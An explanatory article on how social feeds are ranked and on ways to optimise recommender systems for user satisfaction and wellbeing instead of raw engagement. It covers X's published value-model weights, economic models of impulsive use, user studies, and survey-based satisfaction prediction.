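# Recommender systems that serve user wellbeing: predicting satisfaction, detecting harm and changing what feeds optimise

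## How a feed is ranked, and what engagement leaves out

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Social networks, video sites, news aggregators, shops and job boards use them. The feed, the list a person sees on opening a social app, holds a tiny part of what the system could have shown. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that the average user of X (formerly Twitter) sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, so the selection matters a good deal.

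Most recommender systems rank items by engagement, meaning observable behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. A model predicts how a given user will respond to each item, and the items with the strongest predicted response go to the top. This approach is sensible partly because behavioural data is plentiful and users supply it without effort. Engagement is also linked to whether a service survives. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* points out that a system that produces no engagement has no users, and that this is as true of subscription and charitable services as of those funded by advertising. Even the BBC, a public broadcaster, ranks largely by engagement.

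People click on, argue under and stare at things they would rather not have seen or that harm them, so researchers and some companies have looked for ways to rank feeds by something closer to the user's good. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) frames the general problem as whether recommenders align with the values of the people and societies they serve.

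### From a large pool to a short list

Companies keep most details of how they rank feeds private, but X has published much of its code, and the documentation released with the May version describes each stage of ranking (X, 2026).

When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from candidate retrieval, a search through everyone else's posts. That pool is far too large to examine carefully, so the search uses a rough measure of similarity and only needs to avoid missing the good posts. A bigger and slower model then ranks the candidates. Meta's advertising system divides the work in the same way. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* describes a retrieval system that cuts tens of millions of ads down to a shortlist, from which a more computationally intensive ranking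 model picks the winner.

On X, filters next remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that are by blocked authors or contain muted keywords. The ranking model then uses the user's history to estimate fifteen probabilities for each remaining post. Eleven are for actions that suggest interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile or lingering over the post ("dwell"). The other four are for pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula called the value model combines the fifteen probabilities into a single score.

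The last stage is re-ranking. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so the score stays stable from one batch to the next and the system can store it for reuse. However, this means the model cannot take into account that the ten best posts are all about the same thing. Partnership on AI gives the example of a naive news ranker that fills all ten top slots with stories about Donald Trump because each scores well by itself. X partly addresses this with one step that lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and another that adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network. The system then sorts the list, keeps the top posts and makes a final check for spam, gore and deleted posts.

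A post that retrieval misses is never scored, so a good scoring formula cannot make up for a poor pool of candidates. Anyone who wants to change what a feed serves can intervene at several points in the process.

### How a system learns who resembles whom

Retrieval and ranking both rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, learned so that similar ones lie close together. The survey *Embedding in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) opens with the classic method, which starts from a table, R, with a row for every user and a column for every item. The cell R_ij holds user i's response to item j, such as a star rating. Nearly all the cells are empty, because no user has seen more than a small fraction of the catalogue.

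Training looks for a short list of numbers u_i for each user and another, v_j, for each item, such that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product, u_i · v_j) comes close to the cells that do have something in them. Formally, it minimises

Σ (R_ij − u_i · v_j)² + λ(‖u_i‖² + ‖v_j‖²)

where the sum runs over the filled cells only. The first part is the prediction error. The second penalises large numbers, which discourages the model from fitting accidents in the data, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. After training, the dot product supplies a guess for the empty cells, and those guesses are the recommendations.

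Suppose that each list has two numbers. A user has (0.9, 0.1), a recipe has (1.0, 0.0) and a political quarrel has (0.1, 1.0). The recipe scores 0.90 and the quarrel scores 0.19. A person who looked at many such lists might decide that the first number relates to cooking and the second to politics, but nobody gave the system those labels, and in practice the numbers are rarely so easy to interpret.

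People who act alike end up close together because, if the item vectors are held fixed, the best vector for a user depends only on which items that user responded to, and how. Two users with identical records get the same vector, since the penalty term ensures that the minimisation problem has exactly one solution. If their records differ in a cell or two, their vectors will usually differ a little. The same argument applies to items when the user vectors are held fixed, so two recipes that appealed to the same people land near each other, although the system uses no information about what a recipe is.

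X uses a later variant called a "two-tower" model, which has two neural networks. One computes the user's vector from features and past engagement, and the other computes a vector for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. According to Social Media Today, the past engagement covers the last 128 posts the user engaged with, so the feed can change quickly when the user's behaviour does.

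A ranking system can use only the information in its inputs. A new item has no history, which engineers call the cold-start problem. Meta now eases this for ads by having a language model describe each one in terms of shared attributes, so that the system can use data from similar older products to rank a new one. Sometimes data is missing because of an oversight. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the ranking had lacked data on mutual follows. As a result, he said, friends appeared less often in people's replies, and the section came to feel like "a battleground" (quoted in Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026).

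The more basic limit is that closeness between vectors reflects similar behaviour. People who linger over the same crash-diet videos get similar vectors whether they linger out of curiosity, disgust or illness. This is a weakness in a recommender, but the same vectors might also help find the content that harms those people.

### What counts as good or bad for a user

Several notions get mixed up in discussions of feeds, and each can occur without the rest.

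Engagement is behaviour that the system can log. Satisfaction is the user's own judgement of an item or a session, usually given in a survey. The two can differ. Someone might watch a video of a hydraulic press flattening a bowling ball twice, but would call it neither good nor bad. A swimmer might spend only a second on a one-line notice that the local pool will open late tomorrow, and not tap it, but would rate it highly.

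Wellbeing is how a person's life goes or feels over time, so it is broader than satisfaction with any single item. For example, a reader might scroll past a reminder about overdue eye tests and give it a lukewarm rating if asked, then book a test a month later, where the optician catches a problem early.

Unwanted content is whatever a particular user would rather not see, whether or not it breaks a rule. For example, a viewer halfway through a television series would rather not see a post that gives away the ending, but the post does no real harm. Harmful content is likely to damage the viewer or others, even if the viewer doesn't object to it. A father who skims a post that states the wrong dose of a children's medicine may neither like nor mind it, but he may remember the dose and give it to his child.

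Most real items are mixtures, and the most difficult are those that are both harmful and wanted. A person with an eating disorder may search for extreme diet videos, watch them to the end and say in a survey that they were worth the time. High engagement and high satisfaction would both count in favour of showing more of these videos.

### The value model

X's formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action by that action's weight and adds the results to get the final score.

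Score = Σ weight × P(action)

Three invented posts show how the weights affect the ranking. Post A is a quarrel, post B is a friend's news and post C is a recipe. For each, a model has estimated how likely the user is to like it, to comment on it, and to say, if asked, that it was worth their time. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 10.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(worth my time) | Score from likes and comments | Score with 3 × P(worth my time) added |
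|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a quarrel | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| B, a friend's news | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 2.85 |
| C, a recipe | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 2.13 |

When the score counts only predicted likes and comments, the order is A, B, C. The quarrel ranks first, even though it is the post the user is least likely to "like", because 1.00 of its 1.05 points comes from expected comments. Adding the third prediction with a weight of 3 changes the order to B, C, A.

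Both columns use the same posts and predictions, but the ranking is sensitive to the new weight, which somebody has to choose. The friend's news overtakes the quarrel once that weight passes 1.2, but the recipe overtakes it only at about 2.5, so a cautious team that settled on 2 would leave the quarrel in the middle. The weight on comments matters just as much. Without the third prediction, the quarrel comes first whenever a comment counts for more than about 1.4 likes.

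The third column has real examples. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they were with its recommendations. Partnership on AI explains that companies usually train a model to predict such answers and can then include the predictions in the ranking formula alongside predicted clicks and likes.

Real weights have become easier to inspect. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the code, dates X's release of its working weights to 13 August 2026. *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (The Space Lab, 2026) lists weights of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quotation or a share by private message, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Copying a link therefore has forty times the weight of a like, but headlines saying it was worth forty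 likes were misleading about the feed, because each weight is multiplied by the probability of the action and people rarely copy links. If a post has a 0.2% chance of a copied link and a 10% chance of a like, the link contributes 0.04 to the score and the like contributes 0.05.

The same arithmetic explains the large negative weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial reading of a later release, gives weights of 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. At those weights, a post with a 1% chance of "not interested" loses 0.56 points, and its chance of a like would have to be 79 percentage points higher to make up for that. Mick also reports that the "not interested" weight moved in several steps from −43.2 in August to its present value. If the public code matches what runs on X's servers, which he cannot fully confirm, X has been giving more weight to its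 predictions of displeasure. These are still only predictions of what people will press, and many people who dislike a post press nothing.

### From star ratings to viewing time

The first recommender systems relied on people's ratings. GroupLens was built in the mid-1990s to help readers cope with the volume of posts on Usenet, a discussion network. Readers rated posts with a single keystroke, and the system predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix's early recommenders used star ratings. But most people would not rate every post or film, so designers turned to behaviour they could record without asking for ratings, such as whether a user clicked a headline or bought a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was personalising its pages from click histories. Today's feeds combine many behaviours. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) lists likes, comments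 and what people watch, "among thousands of other signals".

The change from star ratings to clicks brought in far more data but lost information about dislike, which is directly relevant to harm. Users can give a low rating to something they dislike, but a user who doesn't click on a post may have hated it, missed it or been in a hurry. Feeds came to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, that captured little about dislike. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the story was valuable to the reader, which left room for clickbait to attract clicks without providing that value. Partnership on AI connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure changes its meaning once people adopt it as a target.

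Designers have mostly responded by using other behaviours as signals. Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that an accompanying file, taken at face value, made a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered worth 75. Such a formula favours posts that draw replies, much like the comment weight that ranked the quarrel first.

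The latest shift in feed ranking is towards time spent on posts. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced two changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* describes: a ranking model that better predicts how long a person will view a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read from beginning to end. The retrieval model may matter more, since it affects which posts are available to rank. How much either model matters is unknown. X already predicted dwell time and has not disclosed how much influence the new models have, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that the announcement does not establish a full rollout or the removal of any existing signal. Alongside the announcement, Musk posted a chart of rising "user active seconds", which no outsider has verified.

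Reading to the end is probably better evidence of value than a reflexive tap, so ranking by it may favour patient explanations. It may also favour suspenseful stories with no substance and arguments that readers cannot leave alone. Time is also easy to mismeasure. Musk has apologised for a fault in X's iPhone app that counted video viewing time twice. Clubic's *Elon Musk annonce un correctif sur X pour limiter les vidéos indésirables* reports that the fault may have filled feeds with videos that users had not asked for. Punto Informatico's *Musk si scusa* explains that the doubled figure could make even a brief view count as strong interest.

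*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter, suggests that how well engagement matches what people value depends on the subject. Users rated tweets from the engagement-based feed slightly higher than tweets from a newest-first timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how spread out the ratings are), so engagement does carry some information about satisfaction. But when the tweets were political, users valued the engagement-ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Tweets from that feed also left users feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. These effects are all modest, and they concern reactions to tweets, so they don't show whether anyone's life went better or worse.

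Models that learn what users like may also be able to detect what displeases or harms them, but that doesn't guarantee that a system using those models will avoid it. In the three-post example, the system had already estimated that the quarrel had only a 0.30 chance of being worth the user's time, but with a weight of zero, that estimate could not affect the ranking. Some companies have given such estimates a weight. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes real recommenders that their operators modified to serve values such as wellbeing, typically with classifiers trained on examples that people had labelled. Before anyone can label an example, somebody has to decide what the label should mean.

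## Choosing what the ranking should serve

A team that wants to label videos as good or bad for a user first needs a goal for the feed, because whether an evening of viewing counts as a success depends on that goal. Suppose Ruth opens a video app at ten o'clock to watch one Spanish lesson, but instead watches clips of failed home repairs until midnight. She does much the same the next evening.

### Five candidate goals

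If the goal is engagement, Ruth's evening went very well because she watched for two hours. Engagement fails as a goal whenever people watch for reasons that have little to do with value.

Long-term retention means users keep coming back over weeks or months. It improves on clicks because someone who feels cheated by a feed can stop opening it. But Ruth did come back, so her evening counts as a success by this measure too. People return out of habit, or because their friends use the app, and a return visit doesn't show whether the last one was wonderful or barely worth the time.

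Stated preference is what users say they want, and it is the goal behind the "worth your time" surveys. Answers depend on what the survey asks, since Ruth may say she enjoyed each clip and also that the evening was a waste. Users answer so rarely that a company has to predict nearly all the answers.

Ideal preferences are the preferences users wish they had. Ruth wishes she wanted the Spanish lesson, so a feed built on these would put lessons near the top, though she may ignore them. More seriously, an ideal can itself be harmful. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want to get better at going without food, and a feed that served this ideal would make the illness worse.

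The last candidate is measured wellbeing, such as whether Ruth sleeps enough and how she feels from week to week. It comes closest to what most people mean by something being good for them, and there are signs that it can differ from what use suggests. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) points to experiments in which people who gave up social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. But sleep and mood change slowly and depend on many other things, so nobody can tell which of Ruth's clips harmed her. Wellbeing is therefore more useful for testing a whole ranking system than for scoring one video.

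### A user with two minds

Most ranking systems rest on the assumption that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption using the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host wonders whether to refill the bowl, but can't tell from how much the guest has eaten whether the guest loves chips or is hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

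Their model treats a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model counts her judgement as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could have done instead in the time that one item takes.
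- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A visit has two phases. In the first, Ruth's reflective self is still getting something out of the videos. This phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each leaves her better off by v̄ − W. In the second, she has had enough, but her impulsive self keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) videos on average. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives

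Expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If she expects the net value to be negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

Here is an invented case in which a video is worth 3 to Ruth and the alternative is worth 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Net value per visit |
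|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.80 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with the original, the feed with more interesting videos doubles both the length of Ruth's visits and what she gets from them. The feed that is harder to stop watching also doubles the length of her visits, but it halves what she gets from them. A company that sees only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart, even if it wants to make her happy and runs a flawless A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new feed and the rest keep the old one.

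In the last row, a visit would leave Ruth worse off overall, so she quits. The company would have seen engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often the heaviest users.

Retention carries information that the length of a visit lacks, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to come back. But Ruth's return shows only that she doesn't expect to lose by visiting. With the numbers above, her longest visits come at p = 10/11, where she watches 15 videos and gains nothing, yet a company could keep her coming back for years. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement always leads to a net value of zero when moreishness is the only thing that varies.

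The best feed for a user may include some moreish videos, because a video that hooks the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose the value of a video rises with its moreishness, from 3 to 3 + 1.25p. Ruth is then best off at p = 0.6, where she watches 6.5 videos and gains 12.25, compared with 10 from the feed with no hooks. The feed that maximises engagement has a p of about 0.94, where she watches about 21 videos and again gains nothing. Engagement and value therefore rise together up to a point, but the company can't tell from the length of visits where that point is.

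The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that Ruth can forecast how her visits will go on average, and it can't show how many real users are in her position. But the conflict seems to be common. *SwitchTube* (2026), a study of YouTube users, cites research in which people reported failing to resist the temptation to use media 76% of the time, the highest rate for any temptation.

Even an accurate record of what Ruth did can be a poor guide to what she wanted, as the two feeds with ten-video visits show. A defender of engagement might still argue that behaviour is more reliable than surveys, because Ruth can say she wants Spanish lessons without giving up any time for them, whereas her evenings show what she will give up time for. The Twitter audit described earlier lends this argument some support, since users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall.

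Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the behavioural record is also skewed towards fast, emotional reactions, which are more frequent and more consistent than considered judgements. That makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly about them. The argument draws on earlier research rather than new measurements, but it gives a reason to expect that more behavioural data won't fix the problem. Lerman recommends measuring reflective preferences separately, for instance with in-app surveys.

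### The documentary that nobody watches

Even if surveys reveal what people value, a feed that just shows the items users would rate most highly can fail, as *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) explains. One of the paper's authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

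Their model gives each item two qualities for each user. Enrichment is the value that the user gets from consuming it, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks whichever available option has the highest choice score:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

A low λ means temptation dominates. The options include something outside the app, which has its own enrichment and temptation. Suppose Ruth's λ is 0.25.

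| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular-science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Repair clip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Outside the app: a gambling site | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Outside the app: going to bed | 8 | 3 | 4.25 |

When the alternative is the gambling site, recommending the documentary leaves Ruth with an enrichment of 1, because she ignores it and gambles. The repair clip gives her 2 and the popular-science show gives her 6. When the alternative is going to bed, the documentary becomes the best recommendation, because she turns it down and goes to sleep, which gives her 8. Extra choice can also do harm. If the app shows the repair clip next to the popular-science show, Ruth takes the clip and her enrichment drops from 6 to 2.

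The recommender that Anwar and colleagues propose therefore picks the item with the highest value of

P(chosen) × enrichment of the item + (1 − P(chosen)) × average enrichment of the alternatives

They prove that applying this rule one round at a time is optimal over many rounds, provided that the company knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In practice, the company would have to estimate these quantities. It would do so by comparing what people choose with how they rate it afterwards, assuming that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. An item that people often choose and then rate poorly is probably tempting. The company must also know how enriching the alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues would find out with brief surveys about life outside the app. This would be hard for a video service, which normally doesn't know whether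 its user should be sleeping instead.

They tested the rule in simulations with 1,000 artificial users and 250 items. The simulations began with 25 rounds of random recommendations, followed by 50 rounds in which each algorithm chose 15 items to show. The rule beat rankings based on enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings and clicks. When the items on the platform were better for users than the alternatives, ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings, because it kept users away from those alternatives. Ranking by a satisfaction score that ignores what people will do instead can therefore do less good than ranking by engagement.

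The artificial users followed the same equations that the rule relies on, so its success shows that the idea is coherent but is little evidence about real people. Another test used film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. That data doesn't record which films users were shown but didn't choose, so Anwar and colleagues simulated this part, and they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. They also say that the model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds such as X or Instagram, where seeing a post is nearly the same as consuming it. A feed of short posts is therefore less likely to recommend something that users never consume, although they can always close the app.

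### Tests with real users

The Twitter audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement and stated preference as goals for ranking. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants judged the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. From the roughly twenty tweets per person, the researchers built a third feed of the ten that person most wanted.

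Tweet authors sounded angrier in the engagement-ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The engagement-ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt more of every emotion the study measured. Anger rose the most, by 0.27, and happiness rose by 0.12.

Ranking by stated preference improved most of this. The tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and readers' own feelings changed in the same way. The feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents. It was less hostile because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. There was no significant difference between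 the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

This gives some weight to the worry that pleasant feeds may be uninformative. A person who asks for fewer upsetting posts may also see fewer posts that challenge them, or less bad news that they need to know. The audit didn't measure what anyone learned, so it doesn't show how much less people would know with such a feed. Two features of its design suggest that the one-sidedness is avoidable. First, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by engagement ranking, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Second, users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many ties. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, instead of at random, hostile content fell a great deal and readers did not see more from their own side. Participants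 were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged single tweets in a survey, so nobody yet knows how people would respond to using such a feed day to day.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test of ideal preferences. In a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people, systems produced personalised recommendations in real time, based either on what each person actually preferred or on what they ideally wanted to prefer. The recommendations aimed at ideals drew somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more inclined to say their time had been well spent, and were willing to pay more. The two-minds model allows for this combination of less use and more value. However, these benefits are self-reported, and people who feel they spent their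 time virtuously may report being better off even if nothing in their lives improves.

Companies will want to know whether people use a platform more or less when it shows them less problematic content. Facebook (2021) reported that reducing exposure to such content in a test raised overall engagement by 2%. That is encouraging, but Facebook had an interest in the outcome, and a single test can't establish that the result would hold for other companies or other kinds of content.

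The rise also doesn't show whether users were better off, since longer visits can mean more value or less. A fall would be just as ambiguous. If Ruth spent less time on an app after toxic comments were removed, she might have lost something she enjoyed or been spared arguments she found hard to leave. Where removing such content did reduce use, the company would have a commercial reason to keep content it would be embarrassed to defend.

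### Who decides what is good for Ruth?

A company that ranks for any goal other than engagement can be accused of paternalism. Ruth is an adult, and a video company has no obvious right to decide that she should be learning Spanish.

Anwar and colleagues reply that no ranking is neutral, because a feed has to put something first and a feed ranked by clicks serves the impulsive self. They compare their proposal to libertarian paternalism, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's view that institutions should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise, but say their recommender imposes no moral standard beyond the user's own desires. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks engagement ranking leaves Ruth alone. It is less reassuring about the company, which still has to infer which of her desires are reflective and will earn more from some conclusions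 than from others.

One remedy is to let Ruth choose the goal herself. Anwar and colleagues suggest offering new users a choice between an engagement-based system and one that aims at enrichment. They predict that users would always pick the second, because their reflective selves would be choosing. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) provides some evidence. Schleef first elicited people's preferences, then had them make choices with the help of a personalised algorithm. They chose options with a higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. They were willing to pay something to get the better algorithm, but according to the February draft, they underestimated how much they would gain from it. The July version adds that the amounts they would pay varied widely. Offering a choice of algorithms therefore seems worthwhile,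 but the "always" in Anwar and colleagues' prediction is probably too strong, and the default will matter a good deal for people who see little reason to switch.

Another remedy is to help people hold themselves to their own plans. *SwitchTube* surveyed 606 American YouTube users to learn how people want to shift their use, as well as whether they want to cut it. It then presents a system that lets users switch between YouTube interfaces and commit to them. In a trial in everyday use, the system improved both short-term satisfaction and how well viewing matched users' long-term goals. A tool like this uses Ruth's own plan as the standard, so the company doesn't need a theory of what is good for her.

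A recommender could also make no suggestion when none is likely enough to help. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies this idea to suggestions of places to visit, where a bad suggestion can mean a wasted journey. One of its rules allows a suggestion only if the outing will probably be worth the trip. The other allows one only if the expected shortfall compared with the user's best alternative is small. In a simulated city, recommendations filtered by either rule left travellers better off on average than ordinary recommendations did, and this held in 34 of 35 variations of the set-up. The rules shouldn't be too strict, because a system that never recommends anything is no better than having no system. The travellers were synthetic, and restraint is harder to build into a feed designed to be endless, but the same kind of rule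 could determine when an app stops playing the next video.

These remedies still leave designers in charge of the options. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object in *Recommending With, Not For* that designers still decide what counts as a good outcome, even when they study users closely. The paper proposes that users, creators and others affected by a system help set its goals and interpret its tests. This would answer the complaint about who decides better than any formula could, but a few dozen participants cannot represent hundreds of millions of users, and people who take part as equals will sometimes disagree about what the feed is for.

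For home repairs and Spanish lessons, Ruth's own considered judgement is a sensible target, and a company that tries to serve it is doing what she asked. Extreme diet videos are a harder case, because a viewer with an eating disorder may want them even on reflection. Holding them back from such a viewer is paternalistic, because it overrides what the person wants. A company that does this needs evidence that the videos cause harm, since a prediction that the viewer will dislike them would be wrong.

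## Asking users and training a model to predict their answers

If Ruth's viewing can't show whether a repair clip was worth her time, the video company can ask her. Asking about every clip would drive her away, so the company has to collect a few answers and train a model to predict the rest.

### Wording the question

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta tried three questions on users of a personalised video feed in 18 countries. Each question had five possible answers and received between 58,872 and 76,263 responses, according to *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta employees. The table shows the answers Ruth might have chosen.

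| Question | About a repair clip | About a Spanish lesson |
|---|---|---|
| "Was this video worth your time?" | Barely | Completely |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | A lot | A moderate amount |
| How likely are you to return to the app "to view more posts like this"? | Very likely | Unlikely |

Ruth answers every question truthfully, but a model trained on answers about time would favour the lesson, while a model trained on answers to either of the other questions would favour the clip. In practice, the answers overlap a good deal. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time and 0.58 with answers about interests, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Many people could still give answers that differ as Ruth's do.

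TikTok asks users whether they liked a video and, in a separate survey, whether the video is suitable for the platform. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper by TikTok employees, explains that anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason, for example that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, disgusting or uninteresting. The reason is useful because a bored viewer and a disgusted one may give the same low rating, and a company would want to treat their complaints differently.

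### Choosing when to ask

Meta's feed showed the question straight after a randomly chosen video, whether the user had watched it, liked it or skipped it. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, waits until the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, say this ensures that the answer is based on a meaningful viewing experience. But someone who leaves a long video after two seconds is never asked about it, so the answers probably leave out many of the videos that people disliked most.

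Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou attaches a questionnaire to about 0.5% of views, and users answer fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, so 10,000 views produce less than one answer on average.

### Who answers

With so few answers, it matters a lot who gives them. Suppose that every item in an app comes with a survey, and that heavy and light users each see 5,000 items. Heavy users are satisfied with 80% of their items and answer 5% of the surveys, while light users are satisfied with 40% and answer 1%.

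| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items seen | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Items that satisfied the user | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 (60%) |
| Answers | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 200 | 20 | 220 (73%) |
| Weight of each answer | 20 | 100 | |
| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 (60%) |

The raw answers show 73% satisfaction instead of the true 60% because five out of six answers come from heavy users. The usual remedy for this response bias is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each answer by the probability of getting it. A heavy user's answer counts 1/0.05 = 20 times and a light user's counts 1/0.01 = 100 times, which recovers the true 60%.

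Real users don't fall into two groups, so companies train another model to estimate the chance that a given user will answer a survey. TikTok's model uses features of the user and the video, and one of the most useful is how many surveys the user has submitted before. Meta's uses age, region, time on the platform and level of activity.

Weighting the answers can change a result considerably. In one of TikTok's tests, the share of answers that called a video sexual fell by 1.44% without weighting and by 3.9% with it.

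Weighting makes estimates unstable when response rates are tiny. If a group answers once in 10,000 views, one careless tap counts 10,000 times. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), from Renmin University of China and Kuaishou, limits this by giving each answer a weight of 1/max(p, M), where p is the estimated probability of getting an answer and M is a floor that the designers choose. With M = 0.02 in the example above, a light user's answer would count 50 times instead of 100, and the estimate would be 67%. The floor makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

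A more serious problem arises when satisfaction itself affects whether people answer. The correction assumes that, among users and videos with similar features in the response model, people who answer are as satisfied as people who don't. Suppose light users still give 50 answers, but the pleased ones answer more readily, and 38 of the 50 answers are "satisfied" instead of 20. The raw figure is then 79% and the corrected figure 78%, while the truth is still 60%. If annoyed light users answer more readily instead, and only 8 of the 50 answers are "satisfied", the raw figure is 69% and the corrected figure 48%, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse.

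Light users answer 1% of surveys in all of these cases, so the company can't tell from response rates which case it is in. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which ratings of randomly selected items differed from ratings of items people had chosen to rate. A company could run a similar check by paying a small random sample of users to answer every survey. That still wouldn't address users who tap a random answer to dismiss the survey, which Yu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

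### Predicting the missing answers

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta trains a model on a small number of survey answers for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. The model is called the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for uneven sampling and nonresponse, then groups the five ratings into two categories, which loses detail but reduces noise.

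Meta's UTIS model is small and predicts the probability that a user will be satisfied with a video. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about the same user and video, as well as features that describe the user's behaviour and the video's content. Because the main model has already learned from a vast record of behaviour, the small model only has to learn how predicted behaviour relates to the survey answer. For instance, it might learn that a video the user will probably watch to the end, but probably won't like or share, tends to be a poor match.

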